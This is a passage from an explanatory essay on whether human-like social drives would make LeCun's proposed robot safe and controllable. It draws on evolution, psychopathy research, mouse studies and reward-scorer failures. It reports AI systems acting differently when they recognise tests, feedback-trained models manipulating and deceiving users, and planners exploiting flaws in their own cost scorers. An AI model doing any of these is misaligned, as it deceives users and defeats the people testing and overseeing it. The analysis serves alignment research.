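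That exchange is mainly about how suddenly abilities might grow. A different reply, about goals, is that evolution's failure lay in how human motives carried over to unfamiliar conditions and had little to do with how finely evolution could control learning. Close supervision in a laboratory doesn't show what a machine will do in conditions its supervisors never created.

Pope's objection is still a reason not to use evolution to estimate how often, or how badly, trained machines will go wrong, but it is less reassuring about LeCun's robot. If the robot's makers took literally LeCun's rule that nothing may alter the intrinsic cost, they would be in something like evolution's position, with a robot learning for years from drives that nobody could adjust. Unlike evolution, they could still watch the robot, retrain its critic or recall it. But Pope's reasons for optimism apply much better to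 a machine whose objectives engineers can edit, as LeCun promised earlier, than to one whose intrinsic cost nobody may change.

### Fitness as a moving target

In the essay that described fitness as a measure of selection strength, Kaj Sotala objects that evolution had no fixed goal for humans to depart from. Selection can favour bacteria that produce a toxin and its antidote in some conditions, and bacteria that produce neither in others. Sotala compares this to rewarding a Go program for winning until it wins consistently, then for losing until it loses consistently, and then for winning again. It would be odd to ask whether the program had kept to its original goal.

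*Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) supports part of this. It examines four major definitions of fitness and argues that, under each, fitness can be understood as a measure of how intense selection is. This explains why biologists can state the basic theory of evolution without mentioning fitness.

The main reply uses moths as an example. If pale moths spread where paleness helps them survive and dark moths spread where darkness does, the favoured colour varies, but it is always the one that helps moths survive and reproduce. Reproduction is therefore a better description of what selection favours than any colour. If a breeder picked moths for their colour, however, colour would be the target.

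Sotala separates two conclusions that people draw from evolution. He accepts the modest one, that when circumstances change, a drive may produce behaviour that differs by an unknown amount from what its origin would have predicted. The strong one is that behaviour will depart from the original goal until it is practically unrecognisable, and he thinks human history is evidence against this. Modern readers can still follow what motivates the characters in Gilgamesh and Homer. A warrior from a raiding tribe might despise office work, but office workers understand his pride in strength and victory, and many of them enjoy the same things in sport.

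His critic pointed out that old drives can produce new behaviour. People have always feared death and cared about others, but for most of history nobody could set out to eradicate a disease. Then, very suddenly by evolution's standards, people built international organisations, manufactured vaccines and wiped out smallpox. Sotala replied that ancient people would probably have cheered if they had heard of a magic that destroyed diseases for ever. He thought people would generally be happy with the result if a machine's drives carried over to new situations in this way.

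The moth reply answers the claim that evolution had no target in any useful sense, but not Sotala's objection to the strong conclusion. That objection helps LeCun a little, but the modest conclusion is enough to justify asking for evidence that a robot's drives will still work as intended in new conditions. Eradicating smallpox turned out well because the drives behind it were concerned with people's lives. The same inventiveness applied to a drive for smiles could lead to the drug that keeps everyone smiling.

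### What kind of success human numbers show

In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Jacob Cannell argues that humans are an evolutionary success, citing their population of more than eight billion. He attributes this success to several layers of drives that back one another up. Every layer fails in many people, perhaps most, but this does not matter for the species as long as enough others have children.

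Critics' published reply, as in the dispute over birth rates, is that selection favours a gene's share of the population, not the population's size. They add that nearly all selection happens between genes within a species rather than between species. Cannell answered that selection works at many levels at once. For example, a gene that spreads by harming the body that carries it creates selection pressure for defences against it.

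One part of Cannell's case holds whichever side of that argument is right. Human drives depart from evolutionary fitness, yet the species has survived, so a mismatch between a drive and its purpose can be tolerable for a very long time.

The size of the human population is much weaker evidence that machines would be controllable. Layers of drives protect a species because one person's failure has little effect on the whole. Someone who never has children does not stop eight billion others from reproducing. A large fleet of household robots might be similar, since the owners of a few disobedient ones could send them back. But if one machine were powerful enough to do irreversible harm, the good behaviour of the rest might come too late to help. Genes also cannot direct, correct or stop a living person, so even perfect reproductive success would not be an example of control.

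### How dependably reward circuits produce values

Pope thinks learning within a human lifetime is a much better guide to AI than evolution is. If he is right, the important question is how reliably similar genomes lead to similar basic values.

Alex Turner, another AI researcher, notes that people born blind presumably get nothing from any reward circuits that respond to sights, such as a smiling face. Yet as far as he can tell, they care about other people no less than sighted people do. He infers that human values form reliably even when some of the rewards behind them change, and asks whether values are as fragile as critics fear. He also argues that people don't simply seek reward, since neuroscientists know how to stimulate the brain's reward system directly but don't arrange to have it done to themselves.

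Turner offers this as an impression and gives no measurements. Even if he is right, blindness removes an input but leaves the circuit in place. A blind child still hears laughter and feels a hug. In Byrnes's theory, the hardwired detectors respond to voices as well as faces, so hearing could train much the same concern. If so, human sociability doesn't depend on sight alone.

A small change can remove a drive that has no backup, as damage to a single gene removed the cat's taste for sugar. A robot that recognised pain only through its camera would be more like the cat than like the blind child. Its designers could copy the human arrangement by giving it several ways to detect distress that did not all make the same mistakes.

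Anthropologists living with remote communities also find much the same psychological universals as elsewhere, which suggests that human reward circuits produce similar concerns in very different cultures. But people with much the same genes have enslaved neighbouring tribes and have campaigned for universal human rights. The circuits seem to have a stronger influence on whether people care about company, standing and children than on which strangers they care about. Social emotions also vary between individuals in the same society. A designer who reproduced the human circuits perfectly could still get a machine that cared deeply about its owner's family and very little about anyone else.

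The same circuits may also produce different values in new surroundings. Byrnes raises this worry in his January 2025 review of the debate over the "sharp left turn" that Soares predicts. He thinks human values still centre on other people partly because substitutes such as puppies and social media engage the social drives only a little. Chatbots with charming faces and voices might engage them much more. One reader worried about powerful people who spend their time among adoring chatbots and never meet disapproval. If these predictions came true, they would show that human decency depends partly on circumstances as well as drives.

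### Old drives and new ideas

Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is not the closest comparison for AI. He prefers to compare the genome to a program's code and a human lifetime to the program's training, but he doesn't think this comparison removes the danger.

Human brains are much the same as they were 100,000 years ago, yet people have gone from stone tools to nuclear weapons. Byrnes attributes this to people's combined abilities to come up with ideas, judge which ones make sense, and keep building on the good ones. He thinks Pope's account concentrates on producing and passing on ideas and neglects judging them and building on them. A machine with all three abilities could arrive at concepts and options that nobody considered when testing its drives.

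To show what this might do to a drive, Byrnes imagines an engineer called Ev who designed early humans. She gave them a love of novelty so that they would explore their surroundings, but returns to find them indoors, exploring video game landscapes. One reader replied that many popular games exercise useful parts of the brain, so Ev's design might still be working. The reader also pointed out that people still avoid injury, even though the dangers now include car crashes. A drive can keep working when circumstances change greatly if what it responds to, such as pain, still accompanies the harm it helps people avoid.

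Optimists expect that if a machine is firmly motivated to obey, understanding people better will help it work out what they want in unfamiliar situations. Byrnes asks whether that motive would stay firm as the machine repeatedly changed its ideas about the world. When he wrote the review, he judged that publicly available models did not yet combine the three abilities to any significant degree, so their good behaviour could not answer the question.

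### How close the match has to be

Yudkowsky and Soares expect even a small mismatch to become dangerous as a machine gains power. They argue that a superintelligent machine would constantly face situations unlike its training because it would have more options. Yudkowsky expects goals that look roughly right in training but that, outside it, are best satisfied by something people never wanted. He doesn't expect a near miss in which a machine values everything people value except music.

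Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who was about to join Anthropic, disputes that conclusion in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025). He accepts that pushing extremely hard towards a slightly wrong long-term goal could leave a world that people would find almost worthless. But he thinks a safe machine needs to follow instructions and reject opportunities to seize power, not to have the right long-term goal. In his view, its motives need only produce safe behaviour in the dangerous situations it actually meets.

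He compares a machine that cares about honesty with one that cares about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that led to the same behaviour in training. Suppose they differ only over whether a magician's trick counts as a lie. Both will still tell the truth if an operator asks whether they have secretly copied themselves to another computer. People also differ over borderline cases of honesty, and we can trust a friend without checking that their concept matches ours exactly.

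Carlsmith thinks that how precise a machine's concept needs to be depends on how the machine uses it. An image classifier can recognise nearly every ordinary photograph of a cat even if its concept of a cat is slightly wrong. The errors matter more when someone searches for the image that the classifier rates as most catlike, because the search favours images that it overrates. He wants a machine to use its concept of honesty to rule out dishonest actions, rather than to search for the most honest action imaginable.

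LeCun's design contains both uses. The planner searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest total cost, so if the cost measures smiles rather than happiness, the search may find plans that produce smiles without happiness. A guardrail that works as an absolute limit is more like the classifier, because it only removes unacceptable plans. But the planner then searches the remaining plans, and one of them may be nearly as harmful as the plan the guardrail removed. For example, a robot that must never touch a bystander might slide a cup of boiling water past their elbow. Carlsmith calls this the problem of the "nearest unblocked neighbor" and regards it as one of the two biggest obstacles to his approach.

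Designers must also decide how much weight to give a prohibition. A machine that gives honesty too little weight will lie when the reward is large enough, while one that gives it too much may become too cautious to be useful, like the kitchen robot that never fetched the cup. Carlsmith's best guess is that absolute prohibitions are a bad idea and that designers will have to find a workable finite weight.

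He cites existing AI systems as evidence, since they often behave well on requests that differ from those in their training. If their motives are already strange, then strange motives can still produce good enough behavior in at least some new conditions. He admits that the standard must be far higher for a machine that could destroy the world, and that a system might behave well only to pass its tests. He thinks it would be "extremely dangerous" to depend on machines smarter than people whose motives nobody understands. He hopes less powerful systems could help researchers find a better method before anyone has to depend on such machines.

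Carlsmith is right that an imperfect motive need not be catastrophic, and this is a gap in the argument from evolution. But designers who rely on his answer have to know roughly which situations the machine will meet. They can do that for a kitchen robot, but it would be much harder for a machine that invents new technology, since its inventions would create situations no one had tested.

### Designers' foresight and evolution's trials

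Designers can anticipate problems that selection could not. Selection could not prepare human drives for contraception before it existed, but an engineer can foresee that a robot might drug people to keep them smiling, and change its cost function before building it. Designers may also be able to give a machine motives that refer directly to their purpose, which selection could not do while people had no concept of genetic fitness. Carlsmith notes that AI models trained on human writing learn early what honesty and helpfulness mean, so developers can try to attach motives to those concepts. A machine may still understand honesty without caring about it, and a robot that learned mostly from video might lack the concept.

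Designers can also test what they have built. As Carlsmith points out, anyone who could have questioned early humans carefully would have found that they didn't value reproductive fitness for its own sake. Developers can put a machine through thousands of invented situations and look for a similar gap between what it was trained for and what it values. They can keep it from having any opportunity to do serious harm while they make it more capable, and test it again before giving it such an opportunity. These tests lose much of their value if the machine recognises them and behaves differently, as Bengio reported some systems do.

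When a test reveals a fault, developers can revise the drive and retrain the machine, whereas selection in mammals generally takes thousands of years to produce a noticeable change.

Evolution's advantage was the number of trials. Animals have been evolving complex brains for about 540 million years. At one generation a year, that would be 540 million rounds of selection, each with enormous numbers of animals facing hunger, predators and rivals. This process tested hunger, fear and parental care, which had to work together in the same animal. No one has yet fully tested LeCun's proposed social drives in a working planner.

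Engineers could run many generations in simulation, as Ackley and Littman did. A simulation can easily score survival, because the program records when each creature dies. But to select for kindness, engineers would need simulated people whose welfare the program could measure, and measuring welfare is the problem they were trying to solve.

Evolution's trial and error also involved an enormous number of deaths. An animal that was drawn to predators died, but others of its species survived. Designers can learn in the same way from a household robot that breaks a cup or even injures someone, but they could not from a machine whose first serious failure left nobody able to correct it.

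## Do emotions make people social and controllable?

Evolution has tested human drives for a long time, but that is a reason to copy them only if they work in people as LeCun says they do. If social emotions make people better behaved and easier to govern, people with weak social emotions should do more harm and be harder to correct.

### People without remorse

Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose classic signs include superficial charm, shallow feelings and a lack of remorse or shame. Psychologists often assess it with a 20-item checklist, the PCL-R, which they score from 0 to 40 after interviewing the person and reading their records. A score of 30 or more normally counts as psychopathy.

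Estimates of how common psychopathy is vary with the method. *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García et al., 2021) combined 15 studies of 11,497 adults outside prisons and clinics and found a rate of 4.5%. In the studies that used the checklist or a version of it, the rate was 1.2%. Among North American prisoners, the checklist gives rates of 15.7% for men and 10.3% for women. *Psychopathy among prisoners in England and Wales* reports lower rates, 7.7% for men and 1.9% for women, in a national sample of 496 prisoners.

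Kiehl and Hoffman (2011), in *The Criminal Psychopath*, estimate that psychopaths are 20 to 25 times more likely than other people to be in prison. *Promoting a Safe Environment in Our Cities* describes a Canadian study that followed 231 prisoners for three years after release. About 80% of those with high psychopathy scores reoffended, compared with around 30% of those with low scores.

These figures fit LeCun's view, but the checklist creates part of the link because it adds points for juvenile delinquency, revoked parole and a varied criminal record, and so partly uses past crimes to predict future ones. It is also hard to tell which psychopaths are dangerous. Queen Mary University of London's *Predicting violence among psychopaths is no more than chance* reports that, in a study of 1,396 male prisoners, predictions of violence for the psychopaths were no better than guessing.

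Alcohol and drugs also explain some of the violence. Chow, Yu and colleagues (2025) reviewed research on antisocial personality disorder, a related diagnosis, in *Personality disorders, violence and antisocial behaviour*. In studies that did not adjust for substance misuse, people with the disorder had about 10.8 times the general population's odds of being violent, compared with 3.9 times in studies that did.

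However, most offenders are not psychopaths. *Psychiatric disorders and violent reoffending* followed 43,840 men released from Swedish prisons, and 25% of them committed another violent crime. If Swedish prisons have about the same share of psychopaths as English ones, at least two-thirds of the men who reoffended were not psychopaths, even if every psychopath reoffended. The usual social emotions therefore don't reliably prevent crime, although a lack of remorse makes it more likely.

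### Injuries that weaken empathy

Brain injuries show cause and effect more clearly, because doctors can see what the patient has lost. The most relevant injuries are to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the middle of the frontal lobes.

According to *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?* (2026), people with damage to this area have trouble recognising fear and disgust in faces. Their bodies also react less than usual when they see pictures of people in pain or are about to make an imaginary choice that would hurt someone. Beadle, Paradiso and Tranel (2018), in *Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Is Critical for Helping Others Who Are Suffering*, tested behaviour as well as feelings. They put patients in a realistic situation designed to arouse empathy, and concluded that people need this area to help someone who is suffering.

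The effects can be worse when the damage comes early. *The neurobiology of moral sense* reports that injuries before the age of 16 can lead to indifference to future consequences and severe antisocial behaviour that other people repeatedly try and fail to correct. This is some of the most direct evidence that emotions help to make people controllable. A parent has few ways to influence a child who doesn't mind the parent's disappointment or can't imagine next week's punishment. LeCun compares his critic, which forecasts future costs, to part of the prefrontal cortex. If the comparison is sound, a robot with good drives and a poor critic might be similarly hard to teach.

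But the injury doesn't simply remove social feeling. *The role of social cognition in decision making* describes how such patients responded to two kinds of test. They were more willing than other people to approve of pushing a man in front of an imaginary runaway trolley for the greater good, as one would expect if they felt less horror. The other test was the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can accept the split or leave both with nothing. The patients rejected unfair offers more often than other people did, so they seem to have reacted more strongly to unfairness. One difference between the tests is that the game involved real money and the trolley was hypothetical.

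*Economic and social values in the brain* (Messimeris, Levy and Le Bouc, 2023) notes that the damage impairs economic decisions as well as social ones, and that researchers don't know whether a single mechanism is responsible. Some of the patients' bad conduct may therefore come from poor judgement rather than a lack of concern for others.

### Anger at free riders

Unpleasant emotions can also help people cooperate. Economists study cooperation with public-goods games, in which each player chooses how much to put into a common pot. In the version that *Towards a Biopsychological Understanding of Costly Punishment* uses, four players start with 20 units of money each. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends up with 32 units. If one player keeps their 20 units while the others contribute everything, the free rider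 ends up with 44 and the others with 24. A player gets back only 0.4 of each unit they contribute, so a selfish player would contribute nothing.

In many experiments on cooperation, players can pay to reduce someone else's earnings. The economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter studied this in 2002 with strangers who would not meet again. Anyone who punished a free rider lost money, and only the free rider's later groups could benefit. Fehr and Gächter suggested that anger made people punish anyway, and that the punishment sustained cooperation.

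Later work supports the part about anger. *Communicating emotions, but not expressing them privately, reduces moral punishment* cites several experiments in which people punished more after researchers made them angry. It also reports that people punish less when they can tell the offender how they feel, but not when they can only express the feeling privately. Outside the laboratory, anger predicts behaviour less reliably. *Altruistic punishment does not increase with the severity of norm violations* found that a serious breach of a norm bothered people about 12% more than a minor one, but that people did not punish it more.

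The claim about cooperation needs more qualification. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) reports results from 7,100 people who played the game under 360 sets of conditions, which varied features such as group size, the number of rounds and whether players could talk. Allowing punishment raised average contributions from 73% to 80% of what players had, so cooperation clearly didn't collapse without it.

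Punishment also costs both sides money. On average, it lowered group earnings from 0.71 to 0.63, on a scale where 0 means that nobody contributes and 1 means that everybody contributes everything. The effect ranged from a 44% loss to a 43% gain depending on the conditions, and the best single predictor of its direction was whether players could communicate. In a test of 40 new sets of conditions, punishment again raised contributions, from 74% to 82%. Earnings fell less than before, from 0.72 to 0.68, and that drop could be due to chance.

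Groups may do better when people choose the rules they play under. Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues repeated a 2006 experiment in seven European laboratories (*The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, 2023). Players could join a group that allowed rewards and punishments or one that allowed neither. In five of the laboratories, most players joined the groups with rewards and punishments, where they cooperated and earned more. The results in the other two were weaker but in the same direction.

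The anger behind punishment isn't always aimed at the people who harm the group. *Justine Effect* (Kuběna, Houdek and colleagues, 2014) studied "antisocial punishment", in which players punish those who contribute the most. *Altruistic punishment is connected to trait anger, not trait altruism* reports that when players can compensate the victim instead, those who still punish tend to be people who anger easily, not especially generous people. A machine with a copy of human anger might help enforce rules, but it might also attack people who had done nothing wrong.

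### Care and killing in the same brain

Parental care is the best example of a hardwired social drive, because researchers have found cells that switch it on. Catherine Dulac's group at Harvard did much of this work in mice.

Male mice that have never mated usually attack pups. In *Galanin neurons in the medial preoptic area govern parental behaviour*, Wu, Autry and colleagues (2014) tested males at different times after mating. For the first 12 days, the males attacked pups. At 17 to 20 days, just before their own pups were due, none attacked and half cared for the pups. By 25 to 27 days, all of them cared for the pups. According to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard's Catherine Dulac and her team locate neurons tied to parental behavior* (2015), the males remain protective until the pups reach weaning age, about three weeks after birth, and then become infanticidal again. Time since mating works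 as a proxy for fatherhood, because pups a male meets in those weeks may well be his own.

Wu and colleagues traced the caring behaviour to a group of cells in the hypothalamus that produce a small protein called galanin. They used an injection to destroy more than half of these cells in 14 males. Three weeks after mating, only 2 of the 14 cared for pups, compared with 9 of 12 males that had the same injection but kept their galanin cells. They also used light to activate the cells in males that had never mated. These males attacked pups in 18 of 19 trials with the light off but only 2 of 18 with it on, when they often groomed the pups instead. *Functional circuit architecture underlying parental behaviour* (Kohl, Babayan and colleagues, 2018) showed that these cells receive signals from many parts of the brain and coordinate the movements, motivation and hormones involved in parenting.

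Other cells have the opposite effect. In *Urocortin-3 neurons in the mouse perifornical area promote infant-directed neglect and aggression*, Autry, Wu and colleagues (2021) found a group in the hypothalamus that becomes active when male mice attack pups but not when they fight adults. Silencing these cells reduced the attacks, and the males still attacked less in a later session when the cells were not silenced. Activating the cells in virgin females made them slower to bring pups back to the nest. However, females that had already cared for pups in one undisturbed session kept doing so in every later session, even when the researchers activated the cells.

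Attacking or neglecting young can help an animal reproduce, so it isn't a sign that a mouse's brain has malfunctioned. Autry and colleagues note that males of some species kill unfamiliar young to gain a reproductive advantage, and that females of many species kill or neglect their own when food is short or predators are close. Abandoning a litter she can't feed may allow a mother to survive and raise another.

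Human parents have done similar things. Families in ancient Greece and Rome left unwanted newborns outdoors, where some died and strangers took others to raise as slaves. In many later societies, parents abandoned or killed babies they couldn't feed or whose sex they didn't want. Stress also makes new parents more likely to develop a mental disorder that harms their relationship with the baby. Researchers can't repeat the mouse experiments on people, so it's uncertain how far the same circuits are responsible. Poverty, law and custom also affect how human parents act.

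A fairly small set of cells can turn an attacker into a carer, which is encouraging for Hinton's proposal to give machines maternal instincts. But mammals' care for their young depends on conditions, so a machine that copied it faithfully might look after people while resources were plentiful and neglect them when electricity ran short. Its makers would have to find everything that turns the care off, and either remove it or make sure it never happens.

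Separate cells promote care and attack in mice, which suggests that designers could copy friendly drives and leave out hostile ones, as Byrnes plans to do. But the two systems are closely linked in some mice. Some virgin females attacked pups after losing many of their galanin cells, while mothers and fathers with similar losses did not.

Even a machine that reliably cared for people would not necessarily be controllable. Mouse mothers defend their pups by attacking intruders, and a machine that cared for one family might treat a repair technician as an intruder.

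### Loyalty, hunger strikes and addiction

Social emotions can also make people defy authority. In a blood feud, a man may kill his brother's murderer because he loved his brother and because his neighbours would despise him for doing nothing. His love and shame are both working normally, but they lead to another murder. Loyalty to their own group can also make people hate a rival group more.

*Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment* lists examples of people sacrificing their own interests for a group, such as caring for the sick, taking risks in war, striking for better conditions and joining movements against authoritarian regimes. People in a popular uprising cooperate extremely well with each other, but not with their government, so the emotions that unite them can make them less controllable.

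People can also override very strong drives. In 1981, ten Irish republican prisoners in Northern Ireland starved themselves to death demanding to be treated as political prisoners. The British government controlled their cells, their food and their release, but neither hunger nor the fear of death made them give in. Monks and nuns give up sex for life, and martyrs in many religions have died rather than renounce their faith.

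These cases are consistent with the idea that costs steer behaviour. In LeCun's terms, a hunger striker's learned cost of betraying his comrades might outweigh the intrinsic cost of hunger. On this account, a hardwired drive can stay fully active without deciding what someone does. Similarly, a cause that a robot had learned to value could outweigh its aversion to hurting people, unless its makers made that aversion an absolute limit.

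In addiction, a drive or reward overrides what the person wants. Drugs such as heroin and nicotine act directly on the brain's reward system, without providing the food, company or safety that usually go with reward. A man addicted to heroin may love his children and feel deeply ashamed, but these social emotions may no longer be enough to stop him from spending the rent money on the drug.

Many people drink without becoming addicted, which gives some support to Alex Turner's argument that people don't simply seek reward. But addiction is common enough that designers can't assume a capable agent will avoid whatever overstimulates its reward system. Addiction can also give suppliers control. A dealer can get an addicted customer to steal, and anyone who could supply what a machine craved might be able to direct it against its owner's wishes.

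### Upbringing, law and equal power

Nobody can say what percentage of good conduct comes from drives, because drives, upbringing and law depend on one another. A mother's disapproval won't teach a child to stop hitting unless the child minds it. Raised by different parents, the same child could learn that hitting outsiders is admirable. A fine deters a driver only if the driver wants to keep the money.

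Evidence on psychopathy shows that other influences matter even when social emotions are weak. Sanz-García and colleagues note that some people with a psychopathic personality never commit a crime. In three studies of managers and other employees, 12.9% of participants counted as psychopaths, though the samples contained only 668 people and two studies relied on questionnaires. If the figure is roughly right, many people with little remorse have jobs and stay out of prison. Self-interest and the law may restrain them, as wages and the threat of dismissal restrain an employee who dislikes the boss.

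Circumstances can also make crime more likely. The review that described the Canadian prisoners cites research in which living in a poor neighbourhood predicted violence even after accounting for a person's own traits. In *High Risk, Not Hopeless*, Skeem and Polaschek (2020) reviewed ways of reducing reoffending among high-risk people, including those with psychopathic traits, and recommended giving them priority for treatment, which makes sense only if at least some of them can change.

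Sanctions depend on power as well as rules. In public-goods games that allow punishment, players can pay to reduce one another's earnings, so free riders risk losing money. If no one could reduce a particular player's earnings, the group could get angry but couldn't punish that player. Only the player's own feelings, such as guilt or concern for the others, would encourage them to contribute. Ordinary people are more like the players who can be punished, since even a very strong man has to sleep and can't fight a whole village. A machine far stronger than people could be more like the player whose earnings no one can reduce.

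The evidence that emotions make people social is much stronger than the evidence that they make people controllable. Damage to empathy makes people less helpful, anger can keep free riders in check, and specific cells in mice can make an attacker behave like a parent. Social emotions make people easier to govern when they care what the people in charge think of them, but help them resist when they don't care. A designer who copied these emotions would still have to decide whose approval the machine cares about, because a machine that cared only about its owner's approval could obey a criminal owner perfectly and ignore the police.

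## Can a cost for caring about people be specified and learned?

After the designers of a household robot decide whose welfare it should care about, they still have to turn that concern into a number the robot can compute from its sensors. A specification failure could happen at this step, and a learning failure could still happen even if the number is correct.

LeCun's 2022 paper doesn't explain how to compute the social drives, so in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes guessed how an engineer might do it and invited LeCun to correct him.

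### Scoring joy, praise and pain

In Byrnes's version, a robot moves around more or less at random while its camera and microphone record. Paid workers then rate the video frames from 1 to 10 on five questions: whether the robot is in the company of humans, whether it is interacting with them, whether people nearby feel joy, whether someone is praising the robot, and whether anyone is in pain. Engineers combine the ratings into one score, with pain counted as negative, and train a neural network to predict the score of any frame. They freeze the network so that later learning can't change it, and add it to the intrinsic cost alongside hunger and the other drives.

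Some readers suggested starting with a network already trained on a large amount of ordinary video. Byrnes replied that any competent engineer would do so, and that it was not the hard part.

*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) describes a similar system for a much simpler harm, a robot arm spilling Skittles from an open bag. The researchers recorded 1,300 attempts, 1,000 of them random movements, and marked the failures by hand. They used these labels to build a filter that overrides movements likely to cause a spill, and tested it on a real arm controlled by either a person or a program. Harm to people would be harder to label than spills, because unhappiness can be invisible and people disagree about what counts as harm.

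Byrnes's main objection is that a scorer could work as its makers intended and still give a high score to something terrible. He imagines a machine that straps people into beds and gives them endless morphine and heroin, until they deliriously thank it for keeping the drip on. The machine has company and interaction, the people feel joy and praise it, and nobody is in pain. If the workers answered all five questions correctly, the scene would get close to a perfect score. A sixth question, about whether the people had agreed to this, would address this case, but the designers would have to think of every such question in advance.

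Byrnes thinks that some failure of this general kind is likely, and sees no strong reason to expect otherwise. He doesn't claim that the machine would necessarily do this, since a person can know that something would feel good without pursuing it, as he does with heroin.

Chatbot developers already face a milder version of the problem. They often train a "reward model" on people's ratings and then use it to train the chatbot. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that this model reflects what people approve of, which may differ from what benefits them, and that it can generalise badly even when every rating is correct. In the experiments in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), some models rewarded directly for users' approval learned to manipulate or deceive them to get it.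 One model that had learned this while giving advice also lied consistently when the researchers moved it to a booking service.

### How a planner finds the scorer's mistakes

A scorer will also make plain errors, and a planner is likely to find them. Byrnes gives the example of a machine that gets a good score from watching films of happy people. It starts making its own films and, while adjusting the settings, discovers that certain odd textures raise the score further. Researchers call inputs like these adversarial examples. An attacker usually designs them to fool someone else's network, but this machine would be fooling one of its own.

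The kitchen robot can make the same kind of mistake. With a risk weight of 3, it fetched the cup by going round the bystander. Suppose its makers now add a frozen scorer that rates the bystander's contentment from 0 to 10, and a social cost equal to 10 minus the rating, and the robot considers a fourth plan: darting through the narrow gap between the bystander and the counter. This would terrify the bystander, so the correct rating is 1. But the labelled video contained no terrified faces at close range, and the scorer rates bared teeth as 10, the same as a broad grin.

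| Plan | Task, energy and weighted risk | Correct social cost | Social cost from the scorer | Correct total | Total the robot uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach past | 15 | 6 | 6 | 21 | 21 |
| Go round | 12 | 3 | 3 | **15** | 15 |
| Stay put | 20 | 5 | 5 | 25 | 25 |
| Dart through | 13 | 9 | 0 | 22 | **13** |

The 13 for darting through is the sum of 5 for lateness, 2 for energy and 6 (3 × 2) for a 2% risk of collision. The scorer gives three of the four plans the right score, but the robot chooses the one with the wrong score. The earlier rule against any risk above 2% would not prevent this, because the plan's risk is exactly 2%.

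Trying to make the robot care more about people by raising the social cost would make the problem worse. If the designers multiply the social cost by 5, going round has a total cost of 12 + 15 = 27, while the total for darting through stays at 13. Darting through, which terrifies the bystander, now has the lower cost by a margin of 14 instead of 2.

The danger also grows with the number of plans the robot compares, so better planning can make the same scorer less safe. Suppose the scorer badly overrates one plan in 10,000. A robot that considers ten unrelated plans has about a 0.1% chance of finding one of these. If it considers 8,000, roughly as many as Meta's V-JEPA 2 system tried before each movement, the chance is 1 − 0.9999^8000, or about 55%. A real search would probably find one more often, because once it finds a plan with an unusually low cost, it looks for others like it.

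An outsider could exploit such errors. *Spoofing the Latent State* (2026) reports that imperceptible changes to a goal image cut one JEPA planner's success rate from 87% to 32%.

### A fixed cost and a changing perception system

One reader of Byrnes's post objected that the input to LeCun's intrinsic cost would be the condensed list of numbers that the perception module and the world model produce, rather than raw video. Byrnes replied that this might help the intrinsic cost handle unfamiliar scenes, but would make the labelling much harder. A worker can judge whether someone is in pain from a picture, but not from a list of numbers.

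The numbers might also depend on which aspect of the scene the machine is considering. If a patient is physically comfortable but has just had bad news, Byrnes would want a low cost while the machine considers the comfort and a high one while it considers the distress. The workers would have to know which of the two the machine was considering.

The perception module also keeps learning after the engineers have frozen the scorer, which can change what the scorer's inputs represent. Suppose that at first the fortieth number in the list is high whenever someone nearby smiles, and the scorer lowers the cost in response. A year later, further learning has produced a more efficient encoding of faces, in which the fortieth number is high whenever someone's mouth is wide open. The scorer still lowers the cost when that number is high, so it now does so when someone screams. Byrnes wrote that he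 was confused about how LeCun's design was supposed to avoid this problem.

The engineers could freeze the perception module too, but then the robot could never learn to see anything new. They could retrain the scorer each time perception changed, but then the cost would no longer be fixed. Or they could give the cost its own perception system and freeze only that.

Some evidence supports the separate system. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) compares three ways of building a robot's safety filter: training the filter on the descriptions that an existing world model produces, training the world model itself to predict safety, or adding a separate encoder (a network that condenses images) trained only on safety labels. The filter with the separate encoder blocked the fewest safe actions and let the robot reach the most goals.

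The paper also explains that if the encoder gives a safe scene and an unsafe one the same description, the filter has to treat them alike. When the task is fetching a cup, LeCun's perception module might leave out a bystander's clenched jaw as irrelevant. A separate encoder could include it, but if that encoder were frozen, it would detect only the signs of distress that its makers knew about when they trained it.

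### Learning the wrong goal from the right reward

Even with a perfect intrinsic cost, the critic can only extrapolate when a plan is unlike anything in the robot's memory, and it will sometimes be wrong. Byrnes argues that the planner would again select for these errors, this time by finding strange plans to which the critic wrongly assigns a low cost. The machine would treat such a plan as a brilliant new idea, even though people would say it exploits a fault in the critic.

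Search already leads robot planners into unfamiliar situations. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) explains that a planner often proposes action sequences unlike those in its training data. The world model predicts the results of these actions badly, and small errors build up from step to step. In an example from *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), the world model predicted that a robot heading into a failure would suddenly jump to a safe position. The safety filter relied on that prediction, so it did not intervene.

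Longer plans leave more room for error. *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (2026) derives an upper limit on how much worse a planner's choice can be than the best available one. The limit grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps in the plan.

A learner can also pick up the wrong goal from a correct reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with a video game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of each level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward only for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved it, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still dodging obstacles. They call this goal misgeneralization because the agent kept its skills in the new levels but pursued the wrong goal.

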